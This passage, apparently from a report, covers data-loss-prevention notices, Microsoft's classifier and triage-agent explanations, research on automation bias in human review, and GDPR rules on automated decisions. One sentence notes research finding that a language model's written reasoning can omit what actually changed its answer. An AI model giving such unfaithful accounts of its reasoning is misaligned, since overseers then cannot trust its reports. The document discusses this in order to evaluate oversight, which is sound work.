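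Even a well-written tip may give only part of the explanation. When a file matches several rules, Microsoft shows only the tip from the most restrictive one, so that the employee doesn't get a series of messages. Microsoft also considers policies running in simulation when it chooses the tip.

### What the reviewer sees

Microsoft gives reviewers more to look at, but how much depends on the detector. The three aids are a contextual summary of the matched text, a redacted preview of the file, and buttons for recording whether the match was correct. The table follows Microsoft's list.

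| Detector | Contextual summary | Redacted preview | Feedback buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custom pattern | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fingerprint | No | No | Yes |
| Exact data match | Only when simulating automatic labelling | No | No |
| Ready-made trained classifier | For most | Yes | Yes |
| Custom trained classifier | No | No | Yes |

Some of these gaps come from the product rather than the detector. An exact data match has a specific matching value that software could easily display, but reviewers of DLP alerts can't see it.

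The analyst's employer trained its own classifier, so the reviewer would get the feedback buttons but not the summary. The buttons may be missing too, because Microsoft lists both features for emails and for files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but not for uploads from computers. Pressing "Not a match" would not retrain the classifier, because Microsoft no longer supports retraining custom classifiers. It tells customers to delete an inaccurate classifier and build a new one from larger sets of examples.

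The results could be different with a ready-made classifier. Of the 77 that Microsoft lists, 68 support the contextual summary and keyword highlighting. These include the Quotation classifier, which looks for offers to sell at a set price, but not the Procurement classifier, which covers bidding, quoting and purchasing, or the classifiers for business plans and source code. The supplier's price schedule could plausibly match either Quotation or Procurement, but the reviewer would see highlighted words only if it matched Quotation.

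### The highlighted keywords

Microsoft's roadmap is unclear about whether keyword highlighting for trained classifiers is available in its separate cloud services for American government customers. The roadmap entry for those services, *Keyword highlight support for document trainable classifiers* (2023), has the status "Launched", but in the text Microsoft apologises that it can't continue the rollout. A different entry covered everyone else. cloudscout.one's *Keyword highlight support for document trainable classifiers* (2023), a copy of Microsoft's notice to those other customers, gives a rollout date of September 2023, and Microsoft's current list of 68 classifiers suggests that this rollout went ahead. A government customer should test the feature before relying on it.

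*Release of Keyword Highlighting & new Business Context Classifier*, a post by a Microsoft employee (ursenha, 2023), announced a feature that shows up to ten words or phrases that contributed to a file's classification. When an administrator tests a classifier on a file, the software also counts how often each term appears, up to ten times. It highlights terms only in files scanned after the feature was turned on, so an older file may have no highlights for that reason alone.

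The announcement says reviewers can "rapidly identify the causes of these matches", but a list of ten terms isn't enough to establish the causes. The announcement also doesn't say how the software picks the terms, or whether it compares the file with an empty file or an average one. The choice of comparison file changed the ranking in the three-term example.

Microsoft also plans to generate a readable description of what each custom pattern detects, with a preview scheduled for October and general release for November (*AI-powered intent for classifiers*, 2026). An administrator could adapt this description for a notice, since a phrase like "customer account numbers" is clearer to employees than a rule name. The plan doesn't mention trained classifiers, and a description of a category can't show why a particular file matched it.

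### Written explanations from the triage agent

Microsoft sells a Data Security Triage Agent that sorts DLP alerts after the software has raised them. *Data Security Triage Agent in Data Loss Prevention* (2025) records its general release in December 2025. The agent labels each alert "Needs attention" or "Less urgent" and writes a summary with its reasons. It leaves alerts it can't process uncategorised.

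These reasons explain an alert's priority but not why the classifier matched the file. Microsoft lists the factors as the sensitivity of the content, whether anyone shared it outside the company, what the policy does, and whether someone removed or lowered a label. The analyst's upload would look serious on the first two because it contains confidential prices and was going to an outside portal. A reviewer could read an accurate explanation of why the alert is urgent and still not know that the supplier wrote the prices.

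The agent may also have examined only part of the evidence. It accepts files of up to 2 MB. If an alert involves ten or more files, it picks the ten that look riskiest based on number of matches, size and recent use, and notes that the summary leaves out the rest. For activity on computers, it works only if the company has already set up a way to collect copies of the files.

Administrators can give the agent instructions in plain English, and the agent shows its interpretation before they take effect. That interpretation needs careful reading. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator asks for content related to tax or finance that contains more than five card numbers or Social Security numbers. The logical version sets the minimum at five instead of six. If "and" takes priority over "or", as is usual, it would also match any tax document, even one with no such numbers. Microsoft's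 software may group the terms differently, or the example may be a loose illustration, but an administrator who skimmed it would probably miss both differences.

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of how well the agent explains its decisions. Microsoft promises "a comprehensive explanation for the logic behind the categorization" in its documentation. Yet *Data Security Triage Agent in Data Loss Prevention* (2026), a Microsoft roadmap entry from April, describes "a critical trust gap reported across multiple customers". According to the entry, analysts who can't tell why the agent made a decision, or how confident it was, go back to reviewing alerts by hand. To address this, Microsoft plans to add a trace of the agent's reasoning and a confidence score. It first scheduled the preview for May 2026 and the release for June, but later moved them to September and October.

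Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the agent's explanations. Research on other language models has found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, so the agent's reasoning trace may do the same. The confidence score will be hard to use unless Microsoft also publishes how often the agent is right at each level.

The agent has also begun to contact employees directly. itelio, an IT company that republishes Microsoft's notices, describes a preview from June 2026 in which the agent sends a Teams message to the last person who modified a file in an alert marked "Needs attention". The feature is off by default and covers only SharePoint and OneDrive. The message names the file, describes the sensitive information and asks the employee to remove it. The agent then sends a reminder each day until they do or the reminder period ends. The last person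 to modify a file may only have fixed a typo, and the agent may have been wrong about the content. A company that turns the feature on should make sure employees can reply that the information belongs there.

The reasoning Box displays next to a file explains a different step, the choice of label. A reviewer can check the classification more directly by comparing this reasoning with the category's written definition than by reading the triage agent's summary.

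### The case for telling people more

A more detailed notice lets people fix their own mistakes. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* describes an accounting department that emails customers' billing information at the end of each month. The software correctly detects the billing data, but the emails are legitimate. A second policy then flags the same documents for containing more personal information than a bill needs. Microsoft first recommends asking the department whether the extra information has any purpose. If the notice named the type of extra information, an accountant might remove it without waiting for the security team to ask.

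Detail also helps employees report the software's mistakes. In another of Microsoft's examples, a company's internal product numbers look like European tax numbers, and employees report the matches as false positives. An administrator then writes an exclusion for product numbers. An employee told only that a file "conflicts with a policy" might suspect a mistake but couldn't identify the product numbers as the cause.

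Finally, people can't appeal on the facts without knowing which facts matter. If the notice names clause 4 and the restriction on outside recipients, the analyst can reply that the supplier set the prices and that section 9 of the contract allows their return. With the default tip, the analyst can only write that the upload is for work. The reviewer will get that same explanation from everyone, including the occasional person who shouldn't be sending the file.

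### The case for telling them less

Details of how a detector works can help someone who intends to leak data, and Microsoft warns that employees might exploit what they learn from policy tips.

Legal scholars disagree about how much secrecy this risk justifies. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky treat gaming as a normal part of automated decisions. People change their behaviour to get a better result, the decision-maker adjusts the system, and people respond again. Laws that encourage or discourage either side have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy, so openness has drawbacks as well as benefits.

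Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued the following year in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that general claims about gaming are overblown. They ask how closely a system's measurements match what the decision is about, how easily people can change what is measured, and whether those changes would lead to a wrong decision. An employee who learns that a rule forbids sending prices to competitors can comply by not sending them, which is what the employer wants. The recipient's identity is also hard to fake if a reviewer checks who controls the address. A classifier's weights are less suitable for disclosure because they reflect how the text is written, not who may have it.

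The two positions are easier to reconcile for a single field in a notice than for a whole system. Suppose that including a field saves an amount b on each of n legitimate blocks. It also raises by q the chance that each of m deliberate leakers succeeds, and a successful leak costs L. The field is worth including if

n · b > m · q · L

The hypothetical company with 200,000 transfers a day wrongly blocked 1,998 of them. If a field saves $5 on each wrongly blocked transfer, it saves $9,990 a day. If one person a day deliberately tries to leak data and a successful leak costs $1 million, the field saves more than it loses as long as it raises that person's chance of success by less than about one percentage point.

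Nobody knows q that precisely, but the fields differ enough for a rough judgement. Naming the category and the clause saves a legitimate sender a lot of time and reveals little, since most people sending a price list already know that it contains prices. The score and threshold give the analyst no facts to use in an appeal, so even a small risk outweighs their benefit. A counterfactual explanation is a poor choice for the sender for the same reason.

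A notice can also expose the document to someone who isn't cleared to read it. Microsoft attaches the blocked email to its notice and sends the notice unprotected. An administrator can have the notice sent to another person as well as the sender. If that person works on the help desk, a confidential merger memo could arrive in their ordinary mail. Microsoft sends outside senders a standard notice with fewer details to avoid revealing how the organization has set up its policies.

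Small fields can disclose a secret too. If the notice includes the rule name, a rule named after an unannounced acquisition would reveal the deal to anyone who triggered it. If the list of matched conditions includes the employee's risk level, the employee might learn of an investigation. Administrators should give rules neutral names and test each notice on an invented case before using it.

### A notice in three tiers

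The company can resolve most of these conflicts by giving each person what their role requires. The analyst needs to know what happened and how to respond. A policy tip for this rule might read:

> This file may contain negotiated prices, and clause 4 restricts sharing them outside the company. You can use the approved shared folder or request a review, giving the recipient and purpose.

This fits within Microsoft's 256-character limit and needs no automatic fields. The word "may" matters because nobody has yet checked the classifier's result. If the product has room for more, as an email or an internal web page does, the employer could add the rest:

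> Your upload of the price schedule to the supplier's portal did not go through. An automated classifier labelled the file as confidential pricing, and clause 4 of the data policy restricts sending negotiated prices outside the company. The classifier can make mistakes, and no person has reviewed this result. You can use the supplier's approved shared folder instead. If you need the portal, you can request a review and explain who set the prices, who will receive them, why they need them and which contract applies. This notice does not mean you have broken a rule.

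The reviewer works for the purchasing department, which owns the data, and needs enough information to decide the case. An auditor, who checks a sample of decisions months later, needs to know which version of everything was in use but usually doesn't need to see the prices.

| Information | Sender | Reviewer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data category and clause | Negotiated prices; clause 4 in plain words | The same, with the full rule | The same, with the version in force that day |
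| Detector result | "An automated classifier" | 0.91; threshold 0.80 | Both numbers and the classifier's version |
| Evidence in the file | Price table on pages 2–5, once the reviewer has confirmed it | Price table and a comparison with the supplier's original | Record of what the reviewer checked |
| Explanation of the score | None | Passages or words, with the method and baseline, or "not available for this detector" | Method, settings and any repeat tests |
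| Other rules that matched | Any that still block the upload | All | All |
| Recipient and contract | The recipient's name, and the contract section once confirmed | Portal owner; supply agreement, section 9 | Source and date of each confirmation |
| The file itself | The analyst's own copy | Relevant pages, or the whole file if cleared | A reference number; contents only for sampled cases |
| Decision | Result, reason and next step | The same, with notes | The same, with the reviewer's name and the times |

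The entry "not available for this detector" keeps the reviewer from mistaking an empty panel for a harmless file.

The reviewer also shouldn't see everything by default. Microsoft requires a separate role to view the contents behind a classification, and even its triage agent needs that role to get the contextual summary. The purchasing manager can read the supplier's prices but may have no right to see a salary table on another sheet of the same workbook. The software could show the manager the relevant pages and send the other sheet to its data owner.

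If the employer later uses the block as evidence against the analyst, the sender's tier of information is no longer enough. To answer the accusation, the analyst would need the detector result, the tests and the reviewer's notes, with other people's confidential data removed.

If an employee is under secret investigation, an unusually short notice could alert them to it. The employer can avoid this by sending the same standard notice to everyone who triggers the rule and keeping the employee's risk level in a separate record that only investigators can open.

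## Do human reviewers and appeals correct automated mistakes?

People sometimes accept a computer's result despite contrary evidence in front of them. A purchasing manager could have the price schedule, the supply agreement and the classifier's score of 0.91 on one screen and still uphold the analyst's block. People can also become so used to false alarms that they stop checking properly. Research on DLP appeals is missing, so the evidence comes from government archives, security alarms, online moderation and general experiments on people working with AI.

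### Reviewing documents for sensitivity

The closest experiment comes from freedom-of-information review in Britain. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) gave this task to eight people who knew the law and had a background in politics or international relations but weren't professional reviewers. Each read 60 real government documents in three batches of 20. An expert government reviewer had already judged the documents and found five in each batch sensitive.

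The participants read one batch without help. For another, they saw predictions from a simulated classifier that found three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15. For the remaining batch, the predictions matched the expert's labels exactly. The researchers didn't tell the participants how accurate either set was.

They measured balanced accuracy, which gives sensitive and harmless documents equal weight:

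balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of sensitive documents judged correctly + share of harmless documents judged correctly)

Someone tossing a coin would average 0.5.

| Predictions on screen | Sensitive documents judged correctly | Harmless documents judged correctly | Balanced accuracy | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 68% | 0.50 | 151 |
| Imperfect (0.70 by itself) | 58% | 80% | 0.69 | 260 |
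| Perfect | 85% | 77% | about 0.8 | 244 |

Without predictions, the participants did no better than chance. The imperfect classifier made them faster and much more accurate, but on average only as accurate as the classifier alone. They didn't simply copy the predictions. In the batch with perfect predictions, every participant disagreed with at least one, and they wrongly marked nearly a quarter of the harmless documents as sensitive.

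The screen also showed the classifier's confidence in each prediction. Participants tended to agree more when confidence was high, but with only eight people, the differences between confidence levels were too uncertain to rely on. Participants read about 95 words a minute faster when they agreed with a prediction than when they disagreed. Difficult documents may have caused both the disagreement and the slower reading, but a reviewer with a long queue still has a reason to agree with the classifier.

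Some of the participants' errors may have been differences of opinion. In an earlier exercise, four expert reviewers judged the same 50 documents, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task also differs from a DLP appeal, where every file has been predicted to be sensitive, whereas 14 of the 20 predictions in the imperfect batch were "not sensitive". And a purchasing manager knows supplier prices far better than these participants knew the government's files.

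Participants in the experiment had to highlight the sensitive text and write a short comment on their decision, so they couldn't properly agree with a "sensitive" prediction until they had found something to support it. The same requirement would suit a DLP appeal.

### Too many alarms

DLP alerts can end up with a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate of how many of the team's alarms were false positives. The researchers asked what people meant by "false positives" and found that most were "benign triggers", the equivalent of benign positives in DLP. For example, a tool might correctly report an outdated version of Java that the computer's owner has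 decided to keep.

Other alarms were simply mistakes. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The centre couldn't turn the alarm off, since the same rule detected real attacks.

Analysts often needed information from outside the alarm to resolve it. In one case, a large flow of data to another company made sense once they learned that their customer had just bought that company. In another, a network was worryingly quiet because the customer didn't work on Fridays. Some outsourced analysts couldn't see their customers' network diagrams because the diagrams were classified. Without them, even a careful analyst may be unable to tell a real attack from normal traffic.

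Poor explanations made the analysts less willing to act. Some tools gave a one-sentence description without revealing their detection logic, and one incident responder had little respect for alarms that came without a reason. Alahmadi and colleagues connect this kind of distrust with the 2013 theft of card data from Target, the American retailer. Target's new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The researchers suggest that Target's staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, though they can't show that earlier false alarms were the cause.

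Analysts at outsourced security centres reported doubtful alarms to customers because they feared that missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. A DLP reviewer who would be blamed for a leak, but not for an order the block delayed, has a similar reason to uphold a doubtful block.

These interviews describe how analysts see their work and don't measure how often they are right. Most of the centres were in the UK and served the security industry, and only two of the survey's respondents used tools based on machine learning. An earlier interview study cited by Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem, though the two groups may have meant different things by the term.

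### Agreeing with a wrong result

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated result more than the evidence justifies. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, for example by upholding a block on a public brochure because the software labeled it "confidential pricing". A reviewer may also miss something the software didn't flag, such as a salary table on another sheet of a workbook in which it highlighted only prices.

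In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI models checked AI-made product video ads, and human reviewers then accepted or rejected the faults the models reported. Reviewers accepted 75% of the reported faults in how the product looked. When people labelled scenes without seeing the models' findings, they found such a fault in only 46% of the scenes the models had flagged.

Two reviewers also checked 60 of the ads without seeing the AI's findings. They marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average, while the majority of the original reviewers, who saw the findings, had marked 58%. Some of the difference may be real faults that people miss unless someone points them out, and one of the two reviewers was new to the ads. But the findings clearly changed what reviewers reported and made them agree with each other more. If two reviewers both saw the classifier's score, a company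 can't assume their opinions are independent.

An explanation ought to help people notice when a recommendation is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The researchers selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each had a chance to correct the other. All the workers who got help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by the LIME algorithm or by a person. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

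On the beer reviews, workers who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89% right, compared with 82% for unaided workers and 84% for the AI alone. People can therefore both correct an AI and benefit from it. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation did not significantly change accuracy, which was 88%. The results for books and logic questions followed the same pattern.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations often helped when the AI was right, but they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when that answer was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and Bansal and colleagues think they may have learned to trust the AI less.

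The researchers also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. Highlighting it only when the AI was unsure made people less likely to follow the AI, but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

These workers learned after every question whether they had been right, and they earned more for right answers. DLP reviewers usually lack both advantages, and one who releases a file by mistake may never find out. But sorting beer reviews doesn't require the special knowledge that a data owner has.

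Showing evidence without a verdict looks more promising. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how well people checked factual claims that an AI assistant was relatively unsure about when they were shown different parts of its output. When people saw only the evidence it had found and the search results, they got 79.3% right where the AI's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% without the assistant. Where the verdict was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference. Some other versions of the output improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the gain.

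In security, *ContextBuddy* (2025) follows the same principle by presenting evidence for and against each possible type of intrusion and leaving the analyst to choose between them. The paper also discusses another approach, delaying the AI's recommendation so that people think first. That can reduce overreliance, but experienced analysts who already distrust AI may then ignore good advice.

In the analyst's appeal, the evidence against the block would include the comparison with the supplier's original and the contract section that permits the exchange. The reviewer could look at both, and at the price table, before seeing the score. If the score and three highlighted terms appear first, the reviewer sees the case for keeping the block before the evidence against it.

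Automation bias also undermines the common practice of judging a system's accuracy by how often its reviewers agree with it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a 2026 study of an AI companion in a security operations centre, cautions that the companion's reasoning influenced the analysts using it, so they couldn't independently judge its accuracy. The study suggests hiring other analysts to redo some of the cases. If a company's reviewers uphold 95% of blocks, the classifier may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be deferring to it.

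### When review helps

The broadest evidence on people and AI working together is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

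| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in experiments where people were better | +0.46 |
| The same, in experiments where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually made people more accurate, but when the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, adding a person usually made its results worse. For example, in one research team's test on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same team's test on identifying birds, the AI also got 73%, but people got 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

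On average, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, so an explanation could still help in a particular case. The experiments predate the current generation of models, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after getting input from the AI.

In DLP, whether human review helps depends on what the company asks the reviewer. A good classifier may be more accurate than a hurried reviewer at detecting confidential prices in a file, so human review could make those decisions worse. But only the reviewer has the contract to check whether a particular supplier may receive the prices. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does clearly better than people. Only three of their experiments had divided the work in advance, and the average gain of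 0.22 in those three was too uncertain to confirm the idea.

A court study suggests that people can sometimes improve on a more accurate AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing cases in which the defendant never answered the lawsuit. Reviewers checked several legal requirements, and without help they were less accurate than the assistant on every one. With the assistant, they followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. On most requirements, people and assistant together matched or beat the assistant alone. This may be because each requirement was a narrow question that a reviewer could check. A DLP appeal could similarly ask separately who set the prices, who controls the portal and what the contract allows, instead of asking whether the block seems right.

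Catching wrong blocks isn't enough, because a reviewer may also release files that the software was right to stop. Let W be the number of wrong blocks under review and R the number of right ones. The reviewer releases a share a of the wrong blocks and a share b of the right ones. If releasing a prohibited file does k times as much harm as leaving a wrong block in place, review does more good than harm when

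a · W > k · b · R

The invented company with 200,000 transfers a day had 1,998 wrong blocks and 180 right ones. Suppose releasing a right block does 100 times as much harm as releasing a wrong one does good (k = 100). For review to do at least as much good as harm, the share of wrong blocks released (a) must then be at least nine times the share of right blocks released (b). A reviewer who releases 90% of the wrong blocks can therefore release no more than about 10% of the right ones.

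In McDonald and colleagues' experiment, participants working without a classifier's predictions cleared 68% of the harmless documents and 67.5% of the sensitive ones. With predictions from the imperfect classifier, they cleared 80% and 42.5%, so they were still less than twice as likely to clear a harmless document as a sensitive one. Reviewers like these would do more harm than good at the invented company. A data owner who compares the file with the supplier's original should do far better, but the company can find out only by testing its reviewers on files it already knows to be harmless or sensitive.

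Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that organisations rarely do that kind of testing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts responsibility to the person at the end of the process. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

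He writes about government, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of liberty or benefits. A blocked upload is usually less serious, but the second objection still applies to an employer that leaves a bad rule in place because employees can appeal.

### Appeals against online platforms

Social media provides the largest record of appeals against automated and human decisions. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's moderation decisions through the platform itself or a certified outside body. According to the European Commission, users challenged more than 100 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed roughly 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in just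 over half of the cases they closed.

Tens of millions of reversals are good evidence that appeals can correct mistakes on a large scale, since the platforms themselves changed those decisions. But neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to challenge. People are more likely to appeal when they feel sure that the platform is wrong, which raises the share of reversals. The figures also leave out many people with a good case who never appeal, because they don't know how or no longer care about the post.

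The cases that reach an outside body have gone through further selection. A user has to know the body exists and care enough to pursue the dispute, and the body has to accept it. Cases the platform has already corrected drop out. Some rulings also aren't based on the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed material, so such a ruling provides no evidence about whether the original decision was correct.

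Selection probably works differently in a company. An employee may not want to argue with the security team, or may have a deadline in an hour and send the file from a personal account instead of appealing. A low number of appeals could mean that employees have found ways around the software.

In January 2022 Emily Dolson, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, posted a notice that Google's software had flagged a file in her Google Drive for breaking the company's copyright rules. The file contained only the digit "1". According to the notice, she couldn't request a review, BleepingComputer reported that month. Other users then tried files containing a single number and reported that some of them were flagged too.

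Google acknowledged the problem on Twitter and said it was working on it. Dolson's complaint succeeded because it was public and the mistake was funny. A user whose confidential spreadsheet was wrongly flagged would have had more trouble attracting attention and couldn't have posted the file as proof. Google's system enforced copyright rather than preventing data loss, but a company's DLP software can make equally absurd mistakes, and its employees usually can't complain about them on Twitter.

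### Fairness and correctness

Appeals can also matter to people for reasons other than the result. Researchers usually study this by asking people how fair a decision or process seems, which is separate from whether the decision was right.

Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision about them to be reviewed. Participants chose between processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They rated human review with participation as the fairest, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome. They also wanted the reviewer to understand their situation and treat them with dignity.

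Mireia Yurrita and colleagues found more mixed results in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They described a loan decision to 267 people and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Lyons's participants compared human and automated review directly, which draws attention to the difference. They were also thinking about someone who would hear their own case, which is much more than general oversight of a system.

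*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) describes an experiment in which people contested a social media platform's moderation decision through different kinds of appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeal to object to the rules, to automated moderation in general or to inconsistent enforcement, and reviewing one decision can't settle those complaints. Similarly, an analyst who thinks the rule on outside portals is foolish may still feel badly treated after getting one file released.

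Participants in these experiments faced imagined or simulated decisions, so they had less at stake than someone whose order is late. The results are still good evidence that an appeal button alone doesn't make people feel fairly treated, and that a chance to explain their situation may matter more.

A reviewer could listen politely to the analyst and give a clear reason, but still wrongly uphold the block. The analyst might well rate that process as fairer than one in which a reviewer correctly released the file with the prices to the supplier in ten seconds, without reading the appeal. Employees who win their appeals are also likely to rate the process higher, so a satisfaction survey that mixes winners and losers will partly measure how often appeals succeed.

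## What does the law require?

The law rarely requires an employer to let an employee appeal a single blocked upload. In the EU and the UK, rights to an explanation and a human review mostly depend on whether an automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Blocking a file usually has no such effect, but a warning, a lost bonus or a risk score based on blocked files may have one.

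### When a block affects the employee

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A data-loss-prevention (DLP) block is normally fully automated, so whether Article 22 covers it depends on how the block affects the person.

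A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as a dismissal does. The block doesn't change the analyst's employment contract. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of online credit, and recruitment without human intervention. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities consider how much a decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person or discriminates against them. The analyst loses perhaps an hour and can use the shared folder instead. An employer may also tell its staff how to send its price lists, whether or not it uses software to do so. The preamble also describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, whereas the classifier evaluated a file.

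The threshold for a significant effect under Article 22 may still be lower than employers expect. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court answered the questions on the basis that Article 22 applied, but nobody had asked it whether such a small refusal was significant, so the ruling doesn't settle the point.

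Pay is a clearer case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of software that calculates a factory worker's pay from productivity data. Automatically cancelling an employee's bonus after three blocks would be much the same. If a salesperson loses commission because data-loss-prevention software held a quote over a weekend, the effect on pay is indirect, and a court could rule either way.

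Dismissals and formal warnings are significant, but Article 22 covers them only if no person really made the decision. A manager's signature may not be enough to show that a person did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

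Insider-risk scores rate how likely an employee is to leak data. Suppose a product adds five points for every block and recommends suspension at 50. An analyst with 11 blocks in a month would have 55 points and be recommended for suspension, even if nine of those blocks stopped legitimate supplier uploads. The product would then be evaluating a person based mostly on its mistakes about files.

The CJEU considered a similar kind of score in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose bank then refused her a loan, and the agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* also applies this test to the facts of Dun & Bradstreet. If managers nearly always suspend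 people whose score passes 50, the employer will find it hard to argue that the score is only advice. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA involved two companies and the Court wanted to prevent a gap in which the bank made the decision and only the agency could explain it. Within a single employer, a court might just ask whether the manager considered anything other than the score.

### Rights over the log

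The analyst has some rights under the GDPR even if the block wasn't significant. A DLP log usually records who tried to send what, where and when, which makes it personal data about the sender. Article 15 entitles the analyst to a copy of that data and to information such as why the employer keeps it and who receives it. An insider-risk score is also personal data, and the CJEU treated the credit profile the agency had generated the same way.

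Access lets people correct mistakes. If a reviewer releases the price schedule but the log still lists an "attempted leak", the analyst can ask the employer to correct the entry under Article 16. A copy provided under Article 15 must not harm other people's rights, so the employer may have to remove a colleague's name or a supplier's secrets. Article 15 also doesn't oblige the employer to release a blocked file.

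If a decision falls under Article 22, the employer can automate it only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse. For decisions based on contract or consent, the employer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. For discipline, an employer would do better to have someone consider the evidence and make the initial decision.

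### What an explanation must contain

For decisions under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and in plain language, and it had to let her understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining, and the company also had to explain why the profile it showed her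 differed from the one that led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to give her more information, including the formula, the value given to each factor about her, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU instead suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, though it concerns facts in a person's record rather than words in a document.

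Applied to the invented risk score, an adequate explanation might read:

> Your score is 55 because the system counted 11 blocked uploads in March at five points each. Nine of them were intended for suppliers. Without those nine, your score would have been 10, below the 50 at which the system recommends suspension.

The analyst could answer this by showing that the nine uploads were legitimate. The phrase "actually applied" also makes it a legal matter whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the procedure that produced the score. An employer that passes on a language model's written rationale without testing it would struggle to show that the rationale is faithful.

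Employers and vendors may object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access in such cases, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would expose other people's personal data. The employer has to explain decisions it makes with a vendor's model, so its contract should require the vendor to supply the necessary information.

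### Has the EU changed Article 22?

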